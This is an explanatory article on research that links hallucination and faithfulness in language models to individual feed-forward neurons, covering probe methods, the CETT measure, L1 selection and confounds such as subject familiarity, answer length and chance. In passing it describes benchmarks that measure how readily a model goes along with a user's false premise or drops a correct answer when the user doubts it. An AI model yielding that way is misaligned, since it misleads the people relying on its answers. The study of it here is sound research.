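# Finding and testing the neurons behind faithfulness in language models

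## What does it mean to tie faithfulness to particular neurons?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text is false or departs from a document the user supplied, but it usually reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. Since 2025 several groups have looked for signs of it in neurons, the smallest units inside the models. They record neuron activity while a model produces good and bad outputs, pick out the few neurons whose activity differs most between the two, and then silence or amplify them to see whether the model behaves differently. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict whether an answer will be a hallucination. The significance of this result depends on what a neuron is and what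 the researchers counted as a faithful answer.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector, called the token's residual stream, and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Each layer contains attention, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Most of the neuron studies focus on the feed-forward networks.

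In recent open models the feed-forward layer computes

$$z_t = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x_t) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x_t), \qquad h_t = W_{\text{down}}\,z_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that enters the layer at token position $t$. The gate matrix and the up-projection matrix each map it to a longer vector. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The result, $z_t$, is the layer's activations. The down-projection matrix maps it back to the original length, and the layer adds that output, $h_t$, to the residual stream. The gated design comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). Older models such as BERT have a single matrix in place of the gate and the up-projection.

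A neuron is one entry of $z_t$. If $w_j$ stands for column $j$ of the down-projection matrix, the layer's output is a plain sum over neurons:

$$h_t = \sum_j z_{j,t}\,w_j$$

Each neuron has an activation, which changes from token to token, and an output vector, which is fixed after training. If a layer has three neurons with activations of 2, 0 and −1, it adds $2w_1 - w_3$ to the residual stream, and the second neuron contributes nothing. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation and so subtract a multiple of its output vector. Silencing neuron $j$ means setting its activation $z_{j,t}$ to zero, which removes its term from the sum.

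*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers. Researchers don't all use the word "neuron" in the same way. Some use it for a single dimension of the token's own vector, and some search the attention modules too.

People expect individual neurons to have meanings in large part because of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to phrases that end in a time range, and another to text about television shows. But a neuron can have a readable meaning and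 still contribute little to what its layer does. In the same study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top candidate for the next token differed from the top candidate of every individual neuron in that layer.

### Faithful, true and correct

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, whereas factuality is agreement with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination, gives an example in which the two differ. A user supplies a document saying that the most recent Summer Olympics, in 2024, took place on Mars, and asks where the Games were held according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", even though the true answer is "Paris".

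The distinction entered the field through work on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a system that summarised a news article about a London mayoral election and added the correct year, 2016, which the article never mentions. They called this a factual hallucination. Such hallucinations were rare, since more than 90% of the material that the summarisers added from outside the article was wrong.

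The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the term first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, then widened to cover false statements in general as models began to answer questions without a source text. Bang and colleagues would narrow it again, to output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. The neuron studies mostly use the broad sense, in which a hallucination is fluent output that is false or that its source does not support.

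They use "faithful" even more loosely. Gao and colleagues label a response faithful when the model answers a trivia question correctly in all ten samples. This label measures factual correctness, not agreement with a document. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) includes both meanings, defining faithfulness as alignment with either the ground truth or the source material.

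This distinction reverses the meaning of some results. Gao and colleagues also test their models on prompts that contain false statements, for instance about Marie Curie, and count an answer that follows the prompt as a failure. In the strict sense, that answer is the faithful one, so anyone who reads "faithful" in their paper as "sticks to the document" will misread the finding as its opposite.

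Research on circuits uses the same word for something unrelated. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out some task, and for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on that task. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, put a number on it:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}$$

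The score $s$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. "Full" is the untouched model. "Ablated" is a model in which average values replace the activity of every component, and "circuit" is one in which only the chosen neurons and the parts not being tested keep their real activity. If the full model scores 0.9, the ablated one 0.1 and the circuit 0.7, the faithfulness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the model's answers are true, so a circuit that reproduced all of a model's errors would be perfectly faithful to it.

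### Producing, judging and keeping to a document

A user can ask a model the Olympics question in three ways, each of which sets a different task. If the user asks only where the 2024 Games took place, the model must *produce* an answer from what it learned in training. If the user offers "A: Paris" and "B: Mars", the model must *judge* which is true. If the user supplies the mistaken document, the model must *keep to it*.

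Of the 2025 studies, Gao and colleagues examine the answers a model produces, while Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, examine its judgements. Li and colleagues take questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 written to invite false answers, and list one true and one false answer under each as lettered options. They measure how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right letter and of the wrong one, and they discard every question the model gets wrong. Gao and colleagues compare questions the model consistently gets right with questions it consistently gets wrong, whereas Li and colleagues compare the two options within questions it gets right. It would be a little surprising if both procedures turned up the same neurons.

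Keeping to a document is even more different, because the supplied text can conflict with what the model learned in training. A neuron that helps a model recall learned facts could help it answer "Paris" when there is no document, but could also lead it to ignore a document that gives a different answer. We can't assume that evidence from one of these tasks applies to another without testing both.

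### From knowledge neurons to hallucination neurons

Researchers were looking for neurons behind particular behaviours before the current interest in hallucination. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons through which BERT, an early transformer from Google, expresses single facts. They gave it sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the resulting changes in the probability of the right word. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Zeroing these neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Neurons picked for high activation alone made almost no difference, and zeroing them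 cut the probability by 1.5%.

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons whose activations predict the correct label in a classification task. They studied RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They computed each neuron's average activation over the training examples, treated activations above the average as predicting one label and those below as predicting the other, and ranked the neurons by how often these predictions were right. On some tasks the best single neuron was as accurate as the whole tuned model. Adding random noise to the top-ranked neurons reduced performance much more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons.

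Both lines of work continued into 2025. Li and colleagues adapted the gradual-activation method and the filtering from Dai and colleagues to find their truth neurons. Gao and colleagues, who cite the skill-neuron study for their set-up, selected neurons by their predictive power and called them H-Neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already questioned whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge at all in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*

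### Detection, causal effect and localisation

Phrases such as "hallucination neurons" or "the neurons behind faithfulness" can express three different claims. The first is detection, meaning that the activity of these neurons predicts whether an output is unfaithful. The second is causal effect, meaning that changing the neurons changes how often unfaithful outputs occur. The third and most ambitious is localisation, meaning that the behaviour resides in these neurons and not equally in others. Neurons can predict unfaithful outputs without causing them. Changing neurons can also affect the behaviour even if it doesn't reside in them, just as unplugging a radio stops the music although the plug doesn't produce it.

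Detection requires the least evidence. Researchers must show that the chosen neurons separate good outputs from bad ones on examples that weren't used to choose them, and that they do so better than an equal number of random neurons. On trivia questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Gao and colleagues reached 76.9% accuracy in Gemma 3 4B with their selected neurons, roughly 35 by their figures. The same number of random neurons reached 62.0%, while guessing would give 50%. The selected neurons are clearly better, but random neurons also carry some of the signal, so good detection is only weak evidence of where hallucination happens.

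To show a causal effect, researchers have to change the neurons' activations while the model runs, leave everything else alone, and compare the outputs. The control is again an equal number of random neurons, preferably from the same layers, since any damage to a model may change its answers. The intervention may also have made the model worse at everything. Cavus and colleagues, who re-tested the H-Neurons claims, concede that their own intervention does not rule this out.

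Localisation requires evidence about the neurons that were not selected. If two neurons rise and fall together, a selection method may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other, even though either would have served. Cavus and colleagues therefore check whether neurons outside the set closely track those inside it, and whether the method picks the same neurons when they resample the data or change the subject. In their re-test, detection and a modest causal effect held up, but localisation did not. Naganna and colleagues, working on arithmetic, add two tests from circuit research. If a behaviour is located in a set of neurons, knocking out the set should destroy the behaviour, and keeping the set while replacing the activity of neighbouring neurons with averages should preserve it.

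The old result on knowledge neurons looks weaker by that standard. Disabling those neurons cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, about twenty times the effect of disabling the comparison neurons. That is a real causal effect, but about 71% of the probability remained without the neurons credited with expressing the fact, so most of what produced the answer seems to have been elsewhere in the model.

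## How does one comparison yield a list of neurons, from labels to selection?

How researchers select a set of neurons affects later tests of detection, causal effect and localisation. Gao and colleagues have a model answer trivia questions, label the answers right or wrong, and measure how much each neuron contributes while the model writes. They then train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those measurements. The neurons with positive weights in the classifier are the H-Neurons. Several later studies modify this method, and some of the changes alter what the resulting list means.

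### Choosing the answers to compare

The questions come from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues have the model answer each question ten times, choosing tokens with enough randomness that the answers can differ. They keep a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, and they collect 1,000 of each kind. Replies such as "I don't know" don't count as wrong answers.

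Taking ten samples per question reduces the effect of luck. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per answer, the chance of getting all ten right is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%. The right group therefore consists mostly of questions the model almost always answers correctly, and the wrong group of questions it consistently gets wrong. The researchers exclude questions the model only sometimes gets right from training, although they later test the classifier on single answers.

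Cavus and colleagues used the same sampling settings when they re-tested the method, but their automatic judge counts an explicit refusal as incorrect. If a model declined to answer a question ten times, they would label those responses hallucinated, whereas Gao and colleagues would discard them. This could matter because a model that admits ignorance is doing nearly the opposite of what H-Neurons are supposed to track.

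Most of the tokens in a response carry no factual claim. In "The answer is Paris", only "Paris" can be true or false. Gao and colleagues use GPT-4o to mark these answer tokens in every response, so that activity on the filler words doesn't obscure activity on the answer. In the notes to their released code, they describe this step as optional but report that training on the exact answer tokens gives more accurate predictions.

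### CETT, a measure of one neuron's contribution

A neuron's activation alone is a poor guide to its influence. If its output vector is very short, even a high activation adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Gao and colleagues therefore use a quantity called CETT, which compares the size of one neuron's output with the size of the whole layer's output at the same token:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\;\lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

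The double bars stand for the length of a vector. As before, $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, $w_j$ is its fixed output vector, and $h_t$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study of invented references, uses the form on the right. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 0.4, and the layer's output has length 10, the neuron's CETT is 0.5 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.02.

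For each response, Gao and colleagues average each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. This gives two lists per response, each with one entry per neuron.

*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure to reduce the computation a model needs by skipping neurons whose outputs are too small to matter. CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", is the length of the skipped neurons' combined output divided by the length of the layer's full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2, and performance on standard benchmarks fell by about 1%. Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time, so their CETT measures how much the layer's output would change, relative to its full length, if only that neuron were removed.

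CETT measures the size of a neuron's output, which is narrower than the "causal efficacy" they describe it as measuring. They compute it from ordinary runs, without any intervention. It doesn't show whether the neuron's output pushes the model towards the right answer, a wrong one, or neither.

CETT also discards the sign of the activation, even though a neuron at −0.5 subtracts exactly what it would add at +0.5. If the neuron in the example had an activation of +0.5 on right answers and −0.5 on wrong ones, its activation would separate the two groups perfectly, but its CETT would be 0.02 in both, so the classifier could not use it.

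CETT is also not a share in the ordinary sense, although Gao and colleagues call it a fraction of the information flow, because the outputs of different neurons can cancel. If a layer had only two neurons, with outputs of length 5 and 4 in exactly opposite directions, the layer's output would have length 1 and the neurons would have CETTs of 5 and 4. A neuron's CETT can also change while its own output stays the same. In the first example, if the length of the layer's output fell from 10 to 8, the neuron's CETT would rise from 0.02 to 0.025. The CETT of every other neuron in the layer whose output stayed the same would also rise by 25%.

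Studies use the name CETT for different formulas, so readers who compare them should check which one each study uses. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) expands CETT as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits" and defines it as the activation times the length of the output vector. This version keeps the sign and doesn't divide by the layer's output, so it would register the neuron that flips from +0.5 to −0.5 and wouldn't react to changes elsewhere in the layer.

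### Which examples count as positive

The 2,000 responses give 4,000 lists of CETT values, half from answer tokens and half from the other tokens. Gao and colleagues label them as follows, where 1 means "hallucination":

| | Wrong responses | Right responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 1 | 0 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0 |

The comparison uses 1,000 positive examples and 3,000 negative ones. The researchers include the answer tokens of correct responses as negatives to rule out neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. They include the remaining tokens to rule out neurons related to grammar or general text quality.

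The label formula in the paper's latest version, the second, is almost certainly a mistake. It still assigns 1 to the answer tokens of *faithful* responses and 0 to those of hallucinated ones. Training on those labels would give positive weights to neurons that are more active when the model is right, so the name "H-Neurons" would be backwards. The surrounding text instead reserves the positive label for the answer tokens of hallucinated responses, and the paper treats the classifier's output as the probability of a hallucination. The strongest evidence is in the notes to the code, which describe the training mode "used in our paper" as one that sets hallucinated answer tokens against faithful answer tokens and non-answer tokens together. Another sentence in the paper gives the aim as finding neurons more active on faithful outputs, which looks like the same mistake.

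A more serious problem is that the intended labels may also select neurons that don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Gao and colleagues write that this labelling forces the classifier to find neurons that are active specifically when the model is giving an answer and specifically when the answer is false. But a neuron that is active on every answer, right or wrong, and inactive on all other tokens would also be very useful to the classifier. When it is active, half of the examples are positives, and when it is inactive, none are, so its inactivity rules out 2,000 of the 3,000 negatives. A classifier that adds up evidence from many neurons can give this one a positive weight and use others to separate wrong answers from right.

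Some H-Neurons might therefore be markers of answer tokens in general. The list as a whole does more than mark answer tokens, since its accuracy was well above chance on a test that used only answer tokens, where such markers don't help. But that result doesn't show that every neuron on the list does more. The code also offers a simpler mode that compares wrong answers with right answers and ignores all other tokens. Its notes recommend this mode to anyone who only wants the highest accuracy, as one would expect if the full labelling trains the classifier partly to recognise answer tokens.

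### The probe

A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity is called a probe. The one that Gao and colleagues use is a logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's average CETT by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_j \theta_j\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the average CETT of neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ is its weight, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the example is a hallucinated answer. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a hallucination. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

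Suppose a neuron has a weight of 50 and its CETT rises from 0.02 to 0.03 while everything else stays the same. The sum on the right rises by 50 × 0.01, or 0.5, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. If the probe's estimated chance of a hallucination was 50%, it would now be about 62%. CETT values are so small that a weight of 1 would have hardly any effect.

A neuron's weight measures its contribution to the probe's prediction, not its causal effect on the model. The weight also depends on the other neurons in the probe, so a neuron that predicts hallucination well by itself can have a weight of zero if the others supply the same information.

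### Why the L1 penalty leaves so few neurons

Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, and the probe has only 4,000 examples to learn from. With so many weights to adjust, it could fit the training labels perfectly by exploiting coincidences and then fail on new questions. Gao and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty to the training objective, so that the probe minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

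The penalty adds a fixed amount, λ, to the total for each unit of weight, however small the weight is. Moving a weight away from zero therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the prediction error by more than λ per unit. For almost every neuron it doesn't, so those weights end up at exactly zero.

The common alternative, an L2 penalty, adds up the squares of the weights instead. A tiny weight, once squared, adds almost nothing to the penalty, so nearly every neuron keeps a nonzero weight. *Multiclass sparse logistic regression on 20newgroups*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends L1 for picking out the most informative features and L2 for the best predictive accuracy. Gao and colleagues faced the same trade-off with hallucinations. According to the notes to their code, they typically got 1–3% more accuracy with an L2 penalty, but no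 short list of neurons.

The L1 probe shows that a short list, with fewer than one neuron in a thousand, can predict hallucinations fairly well. It doesn't show that the other neurons lack the information, because a strong enough L1 penalty gives a short list however widely the information is spread. The small advantage of L2 suggests that at least some of the information lies outside the list.

The L1 penalty also has a weakness when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose two neurons always have identical CETT values and the probe needs a total weight of 50 between them. It could put 50 on either neuron and 0 on the other, or 25 on each. The objective doesn't favour any of these options, because they all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. With real neurons, which are only similar, a small accident of the data can be enough to keep one and drop the other. An L2 penalty would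 split the weight evenly, since 25² + 25² is half of 50². This is why Cavus and colleagues look for similar neurons outside the selected set, and why Chen and colleagues add a small L2 penalty to their L1 penalty, so that similar neurons tend to enter the list together.

The probe has a less obvious bias towards neurons with large outputs, because the formulas of Gao and colleagues use CETT values without rescaling them. A neuron whose CETT differs by 0.01 between right and wrong answers needs a weight of 50 to multiply the odds by 1.65. One whose CETT differs by 0.001 needs a weight of 500 for the same effect and incurs ten times the penalty. The probe can therefore select a larger, noisier signal over a faint but very reliable one. This may suit researchers who plan to intervene, since silencing a neuron with almost no output would do little, but it is another reason not to read the list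 as a ranking of neurons by how much information they carry.

### How many H-Neurons there are

After training, Gao and colleagues keep only the neurons with positive weights, whose greater activity raises the predicted chance of a hallucination. One passage in their paper describes H-Neurons as all neurons with non-zero weights, but the detailed method and the interventions use only the positive ones. Chen and colleagues also keep only positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues count every non-zero weight. This choice matters for interventions because a neuron with a negative weight is more active on the negative examples, such as right answers, so silencing it along with the others could work against the intended effect.

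The paper reports the size of each set as a share of all the model's neurons. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B each have 458,752 neurons, in 32 layers of 14,336. (Vaddi and Vaddi give the same dimensions for the Llama model but print the total as 917K, about twice the correct figure.) The reported share is 0.35 per thousand for the Mistral model, or about 160 neurons, and 0.02 per thousand for the Llama model, or about 9. Because the paper rounds the shares to two decimal places, the true number for Llama could be anything from 7 to 11.

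The gap more likely comes from penalties of different strengths than from a real difference in how many neurons are involved in hallucination, because the two models have similar designs and the same number of neurons. The paper doesn't give the penalty values that would confirm this. Researchers usually set the strength through $C$, which is 1/λ, so a higher $C$ means a weaker penalty and usually a longer list. Cavus and colleagues fixed $C$ at 1.0 and found 9 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, where Gao and colleagues had found about 35. The two teams also judged the answers differently, so $C$ may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model has a definite number of H-Neurons only for a given penalty.

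### Tuning the penalty on an intervention

Gao and colleagues try a range of values for $C$ and keep the one with the highest sum of two scores, the probe's accuracy on examples outside the training set and the language model's performance on TriviaQA while the selected neurons are suppressed. They reason that too low a $C$ would miss neurons involved in hallucination, while too high a $C$ would include neurons the model needs for ordinary language, and suppressing those would damage the model.

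Suppose one value of $C$ gives a probe that is 82% accurate, but the model answers only 55% of trivia questions correctly with the selected neurons suppressed. Another value gives 80% and 60%. The totals are 137 and 140, so the second value is chosen even though its probe is less accurate.

This is a sensible way to find neurons that one can suppress without much harm. But good TriviaQA performance under suppression is partly a result of the selection, which favored values of $C$ whose neurons did less damage. If the model still does well on TriviaQA without its H-Neurons, that isn't independent evidence that it doesn't need them to recall facts. The same goes for an improvement, since a value of $C$ that happened to raise the score was especially likely to be chosen. Comparing the H-Neurons with random neurons on TriviaQA doesn't remove the problem unless the random set was also chosen as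 the least harmful of several candidates.

The problem is much smaller when Gao and colleagues amplify or suppress the neurons and test whether this changes how readily the model goes along with a user. They did not use their benchmarks of false premises, misleading documents and harmful requests to choose $C$. Another benchmark tests whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user doubts it. It takes some of its questions from TriviaQA, but it measures a different behaviour.

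Other groups avoid the problem by tuning without interventions. Chen and colleagues score each penalty on how well the probe ranks wrong references above correct ones and on how few neurons it keeps. Vaddi and Vaddi try five values of $C$ between 0.001 and 10 and take the one with the best ranking score in cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. Cavus and colleagues don't tune $C$ at all. When any of these groups suppress their neurons to see how the model's answers change, the result has had no influence on which neurons they chose.

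## What else could separate the two groups, and how do other methods guard against it?

A neuron may be more active on wrong answers than on right ones because the wrong answers are, for example, longer or about more obscure subjects, not because they are wrong. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will also differ in activity between the two groups by chance. Researchers can guard against each of these explanations, but no single safeguard covers them all.

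### Familiarity of the subject

Language models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names will tend to be more active on wrong answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how much of hallucination detection this effect could explain. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as one giving a person's birthplace. They blocked the attention from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its predictions changed more than those for correct answers did on average, because the model was relying on something it had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names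 often occur together. They called the rest unassociated. These are closer to blind guesses and made up 84% of LLaMA's wrong answers.

The researchers scored several detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. For LLaMA the results were:

| Detector | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
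|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's internal state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views identified the unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probe did, even though they contain no information about what happened inside the model. Some of the contrast between the two columns was expected, because the researchers had sorted the wrong answers by how the model processed them. But a probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors could still do well largely by detecting unfamiliar subjects. Gao and colleagues don't match their right and wrong groups for familiarity, and they may widen the difference in familiarity by keeping only the questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

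The usual remedy is to compare matched pairs, and the closest match is a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, obtained such pairs by sampling eight answers per question and keeping only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Familiarity can't separate those groups, because the subject is identical. The drawback is that all the pairs come from questions the model gets right only some of the time, which Gao and colleagues throw out. The results may therefore not apply to errors the model makes every time. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that signs of truthfulness depend mostly on information flowing from the question when the subject is well known, and mostly on the generated answer when it is not.

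### The model's confidence

A neuron could also separate the two groups by responding to the model's uncertainty rather than to falsehood. In the data of Gao and colleagues, ten right answers to a question must more or less agree, while ten wrong answers can all be different. The wrong group may therefore contain many questions on which the model was guessing.

Lu tested for a closely related confusion. After each answer, Lu asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct, and kept only the pairs in which both replies were clear-cut. For each of four models, Lu took the average difference between the residual stream on right and wrong answers in one subject, either mathematics or film casts, and used it to score answers in the other. If this difference measured correctness, right answers that the model rejected should score higher than wrong answers that it endorsed.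 Instead, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so the difference mostly reflected the model's opinion of its own answers.

Lu worked with whole vectors, so this doesn't show that H-Neurons have the same problem. But many neuron scores also start from an average difference between right and wrong answers, and only cases where judgement and fact conflict can show which of the two a score tracks.

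An easier check is whether the neurons predict errors better than the model's confidence does, measured by the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. The neurons may not do better, since in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) this confidence measure beat probes on internal activations in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters.

### Wording and answer length

Hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detects them as well as sophisticated methods do. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of a model's responses to 85% in the longest fifth. It also found that length did not explain the performance of all the uncertainty measures it tested, so the effect of length should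 be checked for each measure.

One check is to score the detector separately on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that reads internal states, and got AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length bands. The AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of answers, though that group had only 31 examples. Lu instead removed the part of each score that was predictable from the answer's length and probability, and found that self-judgement still carried over between subjects better than correctness did.

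Gao and colleagues deal with wording by averaging each neuron's activity over the answer tokens and using the other tokens as controls. Averaging stops long answers from accumulating higher scores. Answers of different lengths still aren't fully comparable, because the average for a four-token name includes activity on the later pieces of the name, which a one-token answer doesn't have.

Wording may also explain some of the classifiers' most impressive results. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the six models and 43%, worse than guessing, for Llama-3.1-8B. The only faithful response to such a question is to decline or to point out the problem, and a refusal is worded very differently from a confident answer. If that made the two kinds of response easy to tell apart, we would expect even random neurons to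 do well, and in Mistral-7B they reached 81% on this test, compared with 62% on trivia.

### Topic leakage

A probe can do well on new questions by learning which topics or question types the model finds hard. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts the model will answer correctly whenever a question has only two options, without using any information about what the model knows.

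A study of medical questions shows how large the effect could be. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on four models with questions pooled from four datasets. The three specialised medical models got between 57% and 75% of the questions wrong in two sets of exam questions, but only about 5% to 7% in a set of automatically generated ones. From the published counts we can work out the AUROC of a detector that recognises which dataset a question comes from and knows nothing else:

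| Model | Dataset alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

For two of the models, knowing which dataset a question came from separates the two groups nearly as well as the probe does. When the researchers trained and tested Meditron's probe within a single set of exam questions, its AUROC was only 0.61 on one set and 0.58 on the other.

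To prevent leakage, researchers have to keep related answers on the same side of the split between training and test data. Lu does this with both answers to a question. If a dataset words the same fact in several ways, all the wordings should stay together too. A stricter test holds out a whole subject. Gao and colleagues train on trivia and test on biomedical questions, where accuracy across their six models ranged from 66% to 76%, compared with 70% to 84% on trivia.

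### Chance

Suppose researchers test every neuron in Gemma 3 4B for a difference between right and wrong answers and keep those with a p-value below 0.05. Even if no neuron were related to errors, each would have a 5% chance of passing. With 348,160 neurons, that would produce about 17,400 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a neuron would need a p-value below about one in seven million. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that this limits the chance of even one false positive, whereas the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. At a 5% limit, the threshold for the hundredth-smallest p-value in Gemma would be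 0.05 × 100/348,160, or about 0.000014.

Another approach is to shuffle the labels. Researchers randomly reassign "right" and "wrong" among the answers, recompute every neuron's score, and record the largest. After many shuffles, they keep only the neurons whose real scores beat the largest score in at least 95% of the shuffles. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses this rule to find the kinds of input on which a model fails. The rule suits neurons because each shuffle preserves the correlations between them. If the data consist of matched pairs, the shuffling must swap labels within pairs, or it will destroy the matching.

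The L1 probe that Gao and colleagues use can pick neurons by chance, even though it doesn't calculate p-values. If all 348,160 neurons were independent noise, the best of them would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and about 0.56 on a sample with 1,000 of each. On fresh data, either neuron would fall back to about 0.5. Researchers therefore need separate data for selecting neurons and for testing them.

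Even with sound statistics, an analysis can find a signal in a model that has learned nothing. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and, without correcting for multiple tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers fed 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and found activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. They expect correction for multiple tests to remove those correlations. But a probe on the same untrained model also predicted sentiment better than chance, and correction doesn't help with that, because even random weights pass on some information about the words in the input. Researchers can account for this by running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the model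 and measuring how much better the trained model does. Comparing H-Neurons with random neurons from the same trained model doesn't measure that difference.

### Ways of scoring a neuron

Many studies score each neuron separately and keep the highest scorers, where Gao and colleagues fit one probe to all of them. The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activity on hallucinated answers and on faithful ones. The standardised difference divides this by the neuron's spread, meaning the standard deviation of its activity within each group. These two scores can disagree badly:

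| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on faithful answers | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Average on hallucinated answers | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| Spread within each group | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Difference of means | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Standardised difference | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| AUROC, if values follow a bell curve | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Neurons A and B have the same difference of means, but A's activity overlaps much less between the groups, so A is a useful detector on its own and B is almost useless. If the numbers are CETT values, however, B contributes seven to ten times as much to its layer's output as A does, and silencing B would change the model more.

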